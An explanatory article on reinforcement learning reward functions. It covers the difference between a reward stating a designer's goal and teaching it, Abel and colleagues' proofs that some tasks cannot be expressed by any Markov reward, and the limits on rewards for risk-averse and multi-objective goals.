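# Reward functions: whether they can state the intended goal and whether they can teach it

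## The two jobs of a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. Designers use reinforcement learning when they cannot write down the right behaviour, because it is too complicated to compute or because they know too little about the environment. Instead, they supply a reward function and leave the agent to find behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. The reward function's two jobs are to specify the behaviour the designer wants and to provide the signal from which the agent learns.

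A chess example in Sorg's (2011) doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, shows how a reward can do one job well and the other badly. A designer wants a program that wins as often as possible, and so rewards it for winning and punishes it for losing. This reward states the goal exactly, but it is sparse. A game may run for forty moves before the program gets any feedback, and the single number at the end doesn't show which moves led to the result. Sorg notes that such feedback can take a planning algorithm a lot of computation to account for and can be difficult for a learning algorithm to use. A reward for capturing the opposing queen arrives sooner and more often. It may well help the program learn, since a player who is a queen up usually wins, but capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

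### States, policies and returns

A state describes the agent's situation, such as the position on the board in chess. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads, sometimes partly by chance, to the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. A Markov reward is a single number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward for capturing the queen can be Markov, because the position and the move determine whether a capture took place. A bonus for moving the same piece twice in a row cannot be Markov unless the state also records the previous move.

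Actions have delayed effects. An action influences the immediate reward, but also the situations that follow and, through them, the later rewards, so the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the agent's problem as a trade between the two. The usual way to make the trade is to add up the rewards while counting later ones for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

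r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

and the value of a policy in a state is the return that the policy earns from there on average.

A chess program has two possible moves. One captures the queen but stalemates the opponent, which ends the game in a draw. The other is a quiet move that forces checkmate on the next turn. A win earns 5, capturing the queen earns a bonus of 3 meant to speed up learning, and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the capture returns 3 and the quiet move returns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the best policy plays for mate, as the designer would wish. With γ = 0.5, the quiet move returns only 2.5, so a program that maximises its return will take the queen and draw. The bonus has changed which move is best, because without it the capture would return 0 and the quiet move would be better at any discount factor above zero.

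### How a policy learns from rewards

Policy-gradient methods start from a policy that depends on adjustable numbers and move those numbers in the direction that raises the policy's value. In the simplest case each action a has one number of its own, θ(a), called a logit. The softmax rule turns logits into probabilities: the probability π(a) is proportional to e raised to the power θ(a), so a higher logit makes an action more likely. For a task with one state and one step, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update as

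new θ(a) = old θ(a) + η · π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

where the average is the expected reward under the current policy.

The learning rate η is a small constant that sets the size of the steps. The difference between r(a) and the average reward sets the direction, so actions with above-average rewards become more likely relative to those with below-average rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, because the differences stay the same. If all the actions that the policy is likely to take have about the same reward, every push is close to zero. The factor π(a) scales the push by how likely the action already is, so an action that the policy rarely takes gets very little push even if its reward is high.

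In the chess position, with γ = 0.9 and each move's return used in place of its reward, the coin-tossing policy gives the quiet move a push of 0.5 × (4.5 − 3.75) = 0.375 times the learning rate. A policy that plays the quiet move once in a hundred games has an average return of 3.015, so it gives the move a push of 0.01 × (4.5 − 3.015), or about 0.015, times the learning rate. This push is about twenty-five times smaller, although the reward function is the same.

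The factor π(a) appears because an agent learns about an action by taking it. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the effect of a single trial. If the agent draws an action that had probability P, and the reward exceeds the average by A, that action's logit rises by η(1 − P)A. The other actions' logits fall by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their probabilities. Averaging these changes over the actions the policy might draw gives the update above.

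With many states, the push on an action is also multiplied by the share of time the policy spends in that state. The action's advantage replaces the reward minus the average. The advantage is the return expected after taking the action minus the value of the state. A beginner at chess gets little push toward winning moves, because it seldom reaches a winning position and seldom finds the winning move when it does. If it loses every practice game, every game earns the same reward and it can learn nothing from the data.

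The method does eventually reach the best possible reward if it can use exact averages instead of samples. Mei and colleagues proved for the one-state case that the shortfall from that reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. The constant grows as 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. If that probability falls to one in a thousand, 1/c² is a million. This is an upper bound and real runs may be faster, but the guarantee still allows training to take impractically long.

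In a neural network, the logits in different states depend on shared parameters, so training in one state can change the action probabilities in another. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so each update there lowers that action's probability. Because the parameters are shared, the probability of descending at the staircase also falls, and it can shrink exponentially before the agent first arrives there. The agent may then fail to learn from the reward for reaching the goal, even if that reward states the goal correctly.

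### Rewards learned from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same kind of update to language models when nobody can write the reward function by hand. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers first finetune a pretrained model on prompts paired with desirable outputs, which gives the starting policy. People then compare outputs to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Finally, the developers use a policy-gradient method to train the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting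 policy. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. In the terms used for chess, the prompt is the state and the whole output can count as one action. The procedure assumes that there is a ground-truth reward that captures what people want. Developers cannot access it, so they train on the reward model's score instead, which is called the proxy reward.

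### From one reward function to two

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that rewards can state goals. His claim, now called the reward hypothesis, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify what goals must be like for it to hold, without affirming or refuting it. The hypothesis concerns only the first job of a reward, stating the goal. A goal may be equivalent to maximising some reward even if no available agent can come close to the maximum.

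Work on artificial evolution had already separated the two jobs. In Ackley and Littman (1992), *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures learn during their lives from an evaluation that they inherit, while selection depends on whether they survive and reproduce. Singh, Lewis and colleagues turned a similar idea into a general framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They began by asking why hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space when they could eat, and why monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no external reward. They favour the explanation that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself because it contributed to reproductive success. In their framework, a fitness function evaluates the agent's whole history, and a separate reward function drives its learning. The best reward function is the one that gives the learner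 the highest expected fitness.

Sorg carried this over to engineering, distinguishing the designer's reward, which evaluates the agent, from the agent's reward, which guides it. Sorg observes that many reward functions encode the same preferences but may lead to different behaviour depending on the agent. In several of Sorg's experiments, agents scored higher on the designer's reward when they learned from a different one. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call the two roles evaluation and guidance, and say that conventional reinforcement learning confounds them. They also report that an agent with unlimited capability gains nothing from a separate guiding reward, because it already does as well as possible with the designer's own. The second job, guidance, is therefore a problem only for agents with limits, which include all agents built so far.

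*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a reward can state the intended goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They separate the task itself from how Alice conveys it, and treat reward only as a way to convey it. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. These can specify more than a named goal does. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, an ordering of policies can specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, which "reach the goal quickly" leaves open. Abel and colleagues proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. They mention that reward also guides the learner,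 but leave the dynamics of learning to future work.

### Expressing a task and teaching it

They define the first job precisely. A reward expresses a task in an environment when its returns rank behaviours as the task requires. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, every policy in the set must have the highest value achievable from the starting state, and every policy outside it must have a lower value. If the task is an ordering of policies, their values must follow that ordering. Checking this requires a reward (with its discount factor), a task and an environment, but no learner.

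A task that no reward can express differs from one that a designer has described badly. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving and punished for crashing. It drives on the shoulder because nothing in its reward penalizes doing so. Adding a penalty might fix that, but no such addition can help when no reward of the given kind expresses the task.

A reward teaches a task to a given learner when training on it brings that learner to the wanted behaviour within a realistic budget of trials or computation. This depends on the reward, the task, the environment and the learner, including its starting policy, so a claim that a reward teaches a task is incomplete without the learner and the budget. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They started one policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions,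 and another with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The reward expresses the same task for both. But under the update rule, the best action gets the largest upward push in the first policy, while in the second policy the second-best action gets a push more than four times as large as the best action does. The first run converged quickly, and the second behaved quite differently.

Two rewards can therefore express the same task but differ in how well they teach it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, illustrate this with the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more, which are nearly equivalent, although the second is easier to start planning from. They treat expressivity and learning efficiency as separate questions about a way of representing goals.

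The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways, and the chess program can illustrate each of them:

- Expresses and teaches: a reward for winning, given to a program that already wins some of its games.
- Expresses but does not teach: the same reward, given to a beginner that loses every game its budget allows.
- Does not express but teaches: a queen bonus large enough to rank some draws above wins, which nevertheless brings a weak program to winning play.
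- Neither expresses nor teaches: a reward for every move played, which ranks long games above won ones and trains the program to drag them out.

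## A task no Markov reward can state: always move in the same direction

A robot on a grid of squares can step left, right, up or down. Its designer doesn't mind which way it goes, as long as it keeps going that way. Abel and colleagues give this as a simple example of a task that no Markov reward can express. The state is the robot's square and doesn't record earlier steps. A Markov reward can make stepping right better than stepping up in a given square, or make the two equally good, but it can't make the better step depend on how the robot arrived.

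### What the theorem covers

Abel and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions. They consider only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and judge each policy by its value from a fixed starting state. A task takes one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. The acceptable policies might be all those that reach a goal in under ten steps on average. An ordering of policies may leave some pairs unranked, and a set of acceptable policies is the special case with two ranks. An ordering of trajectories, all of the same fixed length, lets a designer ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

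Abel and colleagues define a strict requirement, under which all the acceptable policies must tie for the highest value. They also define a looser one, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

They prove in Theorem 4.1 that, for each of the three forms, there are pairs of an environment and a task for which no Markov reward expresses the task. The theorem doesn't imply that such pairs are common, or that every environment has one. Abel and Ho later restated it informally as holding for any finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

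### The two-state proof

The proof uses an environment with two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Either action moves the agent to the other state, so the agent alternates between left and right forever. The designer wants the agent to use action 1 in exactly one of the states and action 2 in the other, and doesn't care which state gets which action. In logic, this condition is called an "exclusive or".

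There are four deterministic policies. Write V12 for the value of taking action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and name the other three values in the same way. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22. Let x1 and x2 be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and y1 and y2 the rewards for the two actions on the right. Policy 12 earns x1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and y2 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so

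V12 = (x1 + γ·y2) / (1 − γ²)

and the other values follow the same pattern. Adding them in pairs gives

V12 + V21 = (x1 + x2 + γ·y1 + γ·y2) / (1 − γ²) = V11 + V22.

If policies 12 and 21 both beat policies 11 and 22, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand sum. But the two sums are equal for any rewards, so no Markov reward expresses the task, even under the looser requirement.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for action 1 on the left and 1 for action 2 on the right, with γ = 0.9. Policy 12 has a value of 10, but policy 21 has a value of 0, below the unacceptable policies 11 (about 5.3) and 22 (about 4.7). Any change to the reward that raises the value of policy 21 either lowers the value of policy 12 by the same total or adds that total to the values of the unacceptable policies. The same argument applies to two-step trajectories, because the two acceptable trajectories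 together contain exactly the same state-action pairs as the two unacceptable ones.

Suppose instead that every policy is acceptable except 22. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in both states meets the looser requirement, because the three acceptable policies all have higher values than policy 22, even though those values are not all equal. No reward can make the three tie above policy 22. Since V22 = V12 + V21 − V11, a three-way tie would give policy 22 the same value.

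The sum relies on both actions leading to the same next state. Abel and colleagues state that no Markov reward can express the exclusive-or task, whatever the transition rule or discount factor. This follows from a standard result called the policy-improvement theorem. If a policy is not the best from every state, changing its action in some single state makes it better from at least one state and worse from none. Suppose policies 12 and 21 both beat 11 and 22 from the starting state. Any single change to policy 12 produces 11 or 22, which are worse from the starting state, so policy 12 must already be the best from every state. The same goes for policy 21. But then both actions are best in both states, so policies 11 and 22 are just as good, which contradicts the assumption.

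This argument extends to larger environments. If a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The exclusive-or set fails this condition because its two policies differ in both states, and changing the action in only one state gives an unacceptable policy.

The equal sums also have a geometric form. Any policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates count how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by its count. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a single Markov reward and a pass mark can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable points is also a weighted average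 of the unacceptable ones. In the exclusive-or task, the point halfway between policies 12 and 21 is also halfway between 11 and 22.

Miura avoids this problem by using two rewards and setting a minimum value for each. Action 2 has a reward of 1 under the first and −1 under the second, and action 1 has a reward of 0 under both. A policy is acceptable if its value is at least 2 under the first reward and at least −8 under the second. With γ = 0.9, policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 have values of 0, about 4.7, about 5.3 and 10 under the first reward, and the negatives of these under the second, so only policies 12 and 21 are acceptable. The agent now has to keep its use of action 2 within a range rather than maximise anything.

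### Unvisited states and the grid task

A less interesting reason a reward can fail to express a task is that an acceptable policy may differ from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. In a version of the two-state environment where action 2 on the left leaves the agent where it is, suppose the only acceptable policy is action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. An agent that starts on the left and follows this policy never reaches the right-hand state, so it earns the same as it would under policy 22, whatever the rewards are. No reward can therefore rank one policy above the other.

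Abel and colleagues distinguish this problem from the exclusive-or case, which they find more interesting. There, no reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, even though they visibly behave differently. In the unvisited-state case, the policies behave identically and differ only in what the agent would do somewhere it never goes. Miura's definition excludes such tasks, and Bowling and colleagues assume that a designer has no preference between policies that lead to the same outcomes. A designer might still care, for instance because someone could pick the robot up and put it down elsewhere. Giving every state some chance of being the starting state would make the policies' values reflect that concern.

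Abel and colleagues define the grid task by four acceptable policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the robot starts in a fixed square on an open grid, the always-right policy visits only that square and the squares to its right. Another policy could go right in those squares and up everywhere else. It would earn the same return under any Markov reward, but it isn't one of the four acceptable policies. The unvisited squares are therefore enough to make the task inexpressible, regardless of whether the reward would also need to depend on the robot's earlier steps.

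If the designer drops the requirement about unvisited squares and accepts any policy whose actual path never turns, a Markov reward can express the task. The reward is 0 for any step from the starting square, 0 for continuing straight outward along the starting row or column (including pushing against the wall at the end), and −1 for anything else. This works because the four straight paths share only the starting square, so you can tell from the robot's current square which way it has been going.

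The exclusive-or problem returns if the robot may start in any square, because it can then pass through the same square in different directions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) addresses this version by considering policies that are optimal from every state. It proves that a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward only if each state has a set of permitted actions and the optimal set consists of every policy that chooses only from them. If always-right and always-up are both optimal, then right and up are permitted in every square, so a policy that goes right in one square and up in the next is optimal too.

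In an online summary of their work, Abel and colleagues use a cleaner example. The robot starts in the corner of a track of squares around an obstacle and must go all the way round, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every square on the track, so the example doesn't depend on unvisited states. If both routes are optimal, then both directions are optimal in every square, and a robot that shuttles between two neighbouring squares does as well as one that completes the circuit. The looser requirement doesn't help, because the two acceptable policies differ in every square and any policy that goes clockwise in some squares and counterclockwise in others is unacceptable.

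### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For any finite environment and any task of the three forms, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either returns a reward expressing the task or reports that none exists. It works because a policy's value is a sum of the rewards weighted by discounted visit counts. Each condition the task places on the values is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve such systems.

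For a set of acceptable policies, the program has these parts:

1. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy, and of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these near misses the fringe.
2. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal value.
3. Require every fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least a margin ε.
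4. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. If it isn't, no Markov reward does.

In the exclusive-or task, the fringe consists of policies 11 and 22. The program requires V12 = V21, V11 + ε ≤ V12 and V22 + ε ≤ V12. Adding the two inequalities gives V11 + V22 + 2ε ≤ V12 + V21. The sums of values on the two sides are equal, so ε ≤ 0, and the program correctly reports that no reward exists.

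Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours that differ from it in one state. Checking the fringe is enough because of the policy-improvement theorem. Any unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through single-state changes that never lower the value. The optimal policy must be acceptable, so these changes must pass through a fringe policy, which is at least as good as the starting policy. If every acceptable policy is better than every fringe policy, it is therefore also better than every other unacceptable policy.

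The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of the task description, but the description can be very long. If a robot can choose among four steps in each square of a nine-square grid, it has 262,144 deterministic policies, and a designer who wanted to rank them all would have to include the whole ranking in the description.

The procedure also depends on being able to use any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard for orderings of policies when rewards can only be 0 or 1, so a method that always solved it in polynomial time would make every problem in the class NP solvable in polynomial time. Their proof turns a known NP-hard logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to make each of several variables true or false so that a set of conditions all hold, such as "at least one of these three is true"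 or "at least one of these three is false". In the reward problem, each variable becomes a final state whose reward is 1 for true and 0 for false. Each condition becomes an action that leads with equal probability to the final states of its three variables. Ranking that action above one that always earns 0 forces at least one of the three rewards to be 1, and ranking it below one that always earns 1 forces at least one to be 0. Any rewards that produce the required rankings therefore give a solution to the puzzle.

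A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, even when the task is expressible in both. Abel and colleagues prove this as Theorem 4.7, with an example that can be pictured as two buildings. In each, the agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and the task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. An agent that does the task ends up staying in room 1, so a reward of 1 for being in room 1 and −1 for being in room 2 expresses the task. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped and the agent ends up staying in room 2, so the rewards must be swapped too, and no reward based on the room alone works in both buildings.

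The example depends on that restriction. A reward that also depended on the button could be 1 for button 1 in room 1 and for button 2 in room 2, which would express the task in both buildings. Abel and colleagues state the restriction explicitly and suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action. They conclude that the designer needs to know precisely which environment the agent will face. If the designer can list the possible environments, the linear program can combine their constraints and search for a single reward that satisfies them all.

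### How often random tasks are inexpressible

Abel and colleagues tested whether tasks like the exclusive-or task and the circular track are rare by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and running the linear program on each. They used 200 random sets for every data point. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and their standard set contained two policies. They then varied, one at a time, the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

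In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. Noticeably more were expressible under the looser requirement, without the tie. Sets were less often expressible when they contained more policies or when their policies differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues call the effect of these differences perhaps the most striking trend, though they caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

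The one-change-at-a-time condition predicts the trend with difference. A set of two policies can be expressible only if the two differ in a single state. Of the 80 other policies in the standard environment, only eight differ from any given one in a single state, so two policies picked at random with equal probability meet the condition one time in ten. Picking policies at random also limits what the experiment can establish about real tasks, because designers don't choose acceptable policies that way, and many ordinary goals amount to a set of good actions in each state. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are easy to find among arbitrary ones, but it doesn't estimate how often a designer would want one.

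A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the linear program had produced. It used a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall, a goal and a fire. At each step, the agent had a 35% chance of slipping and moving at right angles to the direction it chose. The set contained two very cautious policies. In squares next to the fire, they step in a direction that can't lead into it and rely on slips to make progress.

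The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each, under either the designed reward or the usual one of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Abel and colleagues repeated this 50 times and measured how closely the agent's policy matched one of the two acceptable policies. The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy under the designed reward, but it learned more slowly under the usual reward and levelled off slightly short of a perfect match.

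The designed reward had a large advantage in this comparison because the designer had to know the acceptable policies to build it, and the score measured closeness to those same policies. Abel and colleagues say they expected the faster learning for this reason. They attribute the gap that remained at the end to the usual reward favouring different policies, which are not necessarily worse. Still, the experiment shows that a reward computed purely to express a task can also teach it to a simple learner in a small grid.

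### Putting the last direction into the state

The obvious reply to all this is that the state leaves out something the task depends on. If the robot's state records its last direction as well as its square, a Markov reward can tell a turn from a straight step. The reward for taking step a in a square, when the last direction was d, is

r(square, d, a) = 0 if a = d or if this is the first step, and −1 otherwise.

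A policy that never turns has a return of 0, and any policy that turns has a negative return for any discount factor above zero. The best policies are therefore exactly those that never turn, so the reward expresses the task.

Adding the last direction to the state makes the state space larger. A grid of n squares needs 5n states, since the last direction can be any of four or "none yet", so a ten-by-ten grid goes from 100 states to 500. If the robot always starts in the same square, only that square needs a "none yet" version, and 401 states are enough. On a circular track of eight squares with a fixed start, the last direction is either clockwise or counterclockwise, which makes 17 states. The exclusive-or task goes from two states to five, and the reward penalizes repeating the last action. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others, in a 2022 follow-up, resolved the exclusive-or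 example with a simple procedure for constructing states.

Adding the last direction to the state also changes the task slightly. If the robot can start anywhere, a policy that goes right from one starting square and up from another satisfies the new reward, because neither run contains a turn. Each of the four original policies goes in the same direction from every square. A reward could require that only if the state also included the direction from earlier runs. The added memory solves the exclusive-or problem, but policies that differ only in states the robot never reaches still tie, as before.

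Abel and colleagues anticipated the reply. They assume that the designer receives an environment whose states someone has already chosen, and they note that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the states must change too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests that the negative results have a practical use, because when the linear program finds no reward, the state may be missing something the agent needs for the task.

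Whether the reply rescues the reward hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is read. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of slides on this work, formalises it as the claim that for any task and any environment, there is a reward function that realises the task. If the reward must be Markov in the states of that environment, the circular track refutes the claim. Sutton's original sentence doesn't mention states or the Markov property, so a defender can say that a designer who cares about direction should have included it in the state, and on that reading the track is not a counterexample.

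That defence lets a designer put anything into the state, including the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that a suitable reward then always exists, provided that the designer's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. At each step, this reward equals the amount by which the step makes the history so far more desirable. But such a reward may require perfect memory of everything that has happened. A robot with four possible steps has about a trillion possible step sequences after twenty moves, so a learner will almost never see the same long history twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

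The reply is convincing for the grid because the task needs so little memory. Once the designer can choose the state, the useful question is how much memory a task needs. Reward machines are one way to supply that memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a reward Markov again.

It also matters whether the agent has access to the memory. On the circular track, a monitoring device could record the robot's direction and deduct a point whenever it turned back or stood still, while the robot saw only its current square. This would express the task exactly, because the clockwise and counterclockwise policies would lose no points and every other deterministic policy would eventually lose some. But the robot would sometimes lose a point and sometimes not for the same step in the same square, for reasons it couldn't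 observe, and standard learning methods assume that this doesn't happen. If the robot's own state includes the direction, it loses a point immediately and consistently for every mistake. A Q-learner then has to estimate 68 action values instead of 32, but it can learn the right step in each state from the immediate reward alone.

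## Avoiding risk and balancing several aims: when one number is enough

An agent serves two people and has three policies to choose from. Policy A gives the first person a return of 10 and the second person 0, policy B gives the first person 0 and the second person 10, and policy C gives each person 4. A designer who wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible prefers C, because A and B each leave someone with 0.

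A weighted sum, the obvious way to combine two returns into one, can't put C first if the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. At least one weight must be a half or more, so A or B scores at least 5, while C always scores 4. Negative weights don't help. With a weight of −1 on each person's return, C beats A and B, but a policy that gives both people nothing beats C.

### From weighted sums to all Markov rewards

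A Markov reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of what the two people receive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by assigning a reward of +1 to each action that policy would take and −1 to every other action.

However, the designer has to know the right policy already, and this reward ranks the other policies by how closely they copy it, not by how the two people fare. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* therefore sets a higher standard, requiring the reward to rank every policy as the designer does, including policies that choose actions at random. Training on a hard task seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

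If random policies are allowed, the example rules out every Markov reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin between A and B gives each person 5 on average, so a designer who goes by expected returns must rank it above C. But under any reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of A and B. If C has a higher value than both A and B, it also has a higher value than their average, so no reward can rank C above both of them but below the coin toss.

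By the general theorem, a Markov reward can express an objective built from several expected returns only if some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. If two policies have the same expected return under each original reward, the designer ranks them equally, so the Markov reward must give them equal values. These expected returns and the value under any Markov reward are all linear functions of the policy's discounted visit counts. A linear function that can't change while several others stay fixed must be a weighted sum of those others, plus a constant. John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in welfare economics in 1955. He showed that if a group's preferences follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

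The theorem leaves little room for the usual ways of balancing aims:

- Helping the worse-off person is expressible only if the same person is worst off under every policy, in which case that person's reward is enough.
- Strict priority, in which a second aim only breaks ties in the first, is inexpressible as soon as two of the rewards rank policies in ways that are neither identical nor exactly opposite. Rewards that tie every policy don't count.
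- Counting how many targets a policy meets is inexpressible if some policies meet a target and others miss it.
- Maximising one return while keeping another above a minimum is expressible only if both rewards rank policies identically, or if the minimum never separates one policy from another.

A designer might object to the coin toss because it always leaves one person with nothing. This designer cares about the lower of the two returns people actually receive, not the lower of their average returns. Taking the minimum before averaging gives 0 for the coin toss and 4 for C, so a reward equal to the lower return expresses the goal for a single choice. Over many steps, pursuing the goal requires memory, because whom to help next depends on what each person has received so far.

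### Preferring a sure thing

A similar problem arises with a single aim when the designer wants to avoid risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference with a concave function of the return, such as the square root, which rises more slowly as the return grows. With the square root, the sure return scores √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble scores half of √11, or about 1.66.

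Taking the square root of each reward instead can reverse the ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 followed by 0 has a return of 9, and two rewards of 4 have a return of 7.6. With square roots, the returns are 3 and 3.8.

Choosing a different Markov reward doesn't solve this problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that if two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's returns equal the other's times a positive constant, plus another constant. The standard models of risk aversion, including square roots and logarithms, don't have this form. The result may also hold for discount factors below 0.5, but designers usually choose 0.9 or more anyway.

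The theorem covers all sequences, including those that can't occur in a particular environment. If the environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each final state, a designer can apply any function to the return by adjusting the rewards along the branches. The designer needs to know the tree in detail to do this, and the resulting reward may produce different behaviour in other environments.

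### Tasks about what could happen

Some instructions concern what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start." *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* calls such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. One version of this task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't return to the start. The reward for a step then depends on how the whole environment works as well as on the step itself.

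In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can reproduce the ranking. The designer finds the states the agent can't come back from and penalizes entering them. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible in the environment. If a door locks behind the robot in one building but not in another, a penalty for going through it makes sense only in the first.

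Of the three limits, this one matters least to a designer who has a reliable map of the environment. The paper objects that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments, where nobody can list the states in advance. It also gives a practical reason for wanting modal tasks. An agent trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it learns to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger, not only the dangerous states themselves.

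A learner can sometimes be trained on a task that no Markov reward expresses. Researchers already have special algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also sketches a general method for several aims, which works if the rule combining the expected returns is smooth. The method applies policy gradients to the combined score. By the chain rule, each update matches one on a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change during training. With a smoothed version of the worse-off rule, most of the weight goes to whichever person is currently doing worse, which no fixed weighted sum can do.

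### Five axioms for a Markov reward

The results so far concern whether a reward fits particular goals. Bowling and colleagues instead ask what conditions a designer's preferences must meet for a fitting reward to exist. They start from preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries, which produce different histories with given probabilities. Four of their five axioms for these preferences come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is new.

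- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference between an apple and a banana is allowed. A designer who can't compare a just outcome with a merciful one, and isn't indifferent either, violates the axiom.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. A cycle of strict preferences violates it.
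- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The designer who helps the worse-off person violates it. This designer prefers C to A. But an even chance of C or B gives expected returns of (2, 7), and an even chance of A or B gives (5, 5), so after the mixing the designer prefers the lottery that contains A.
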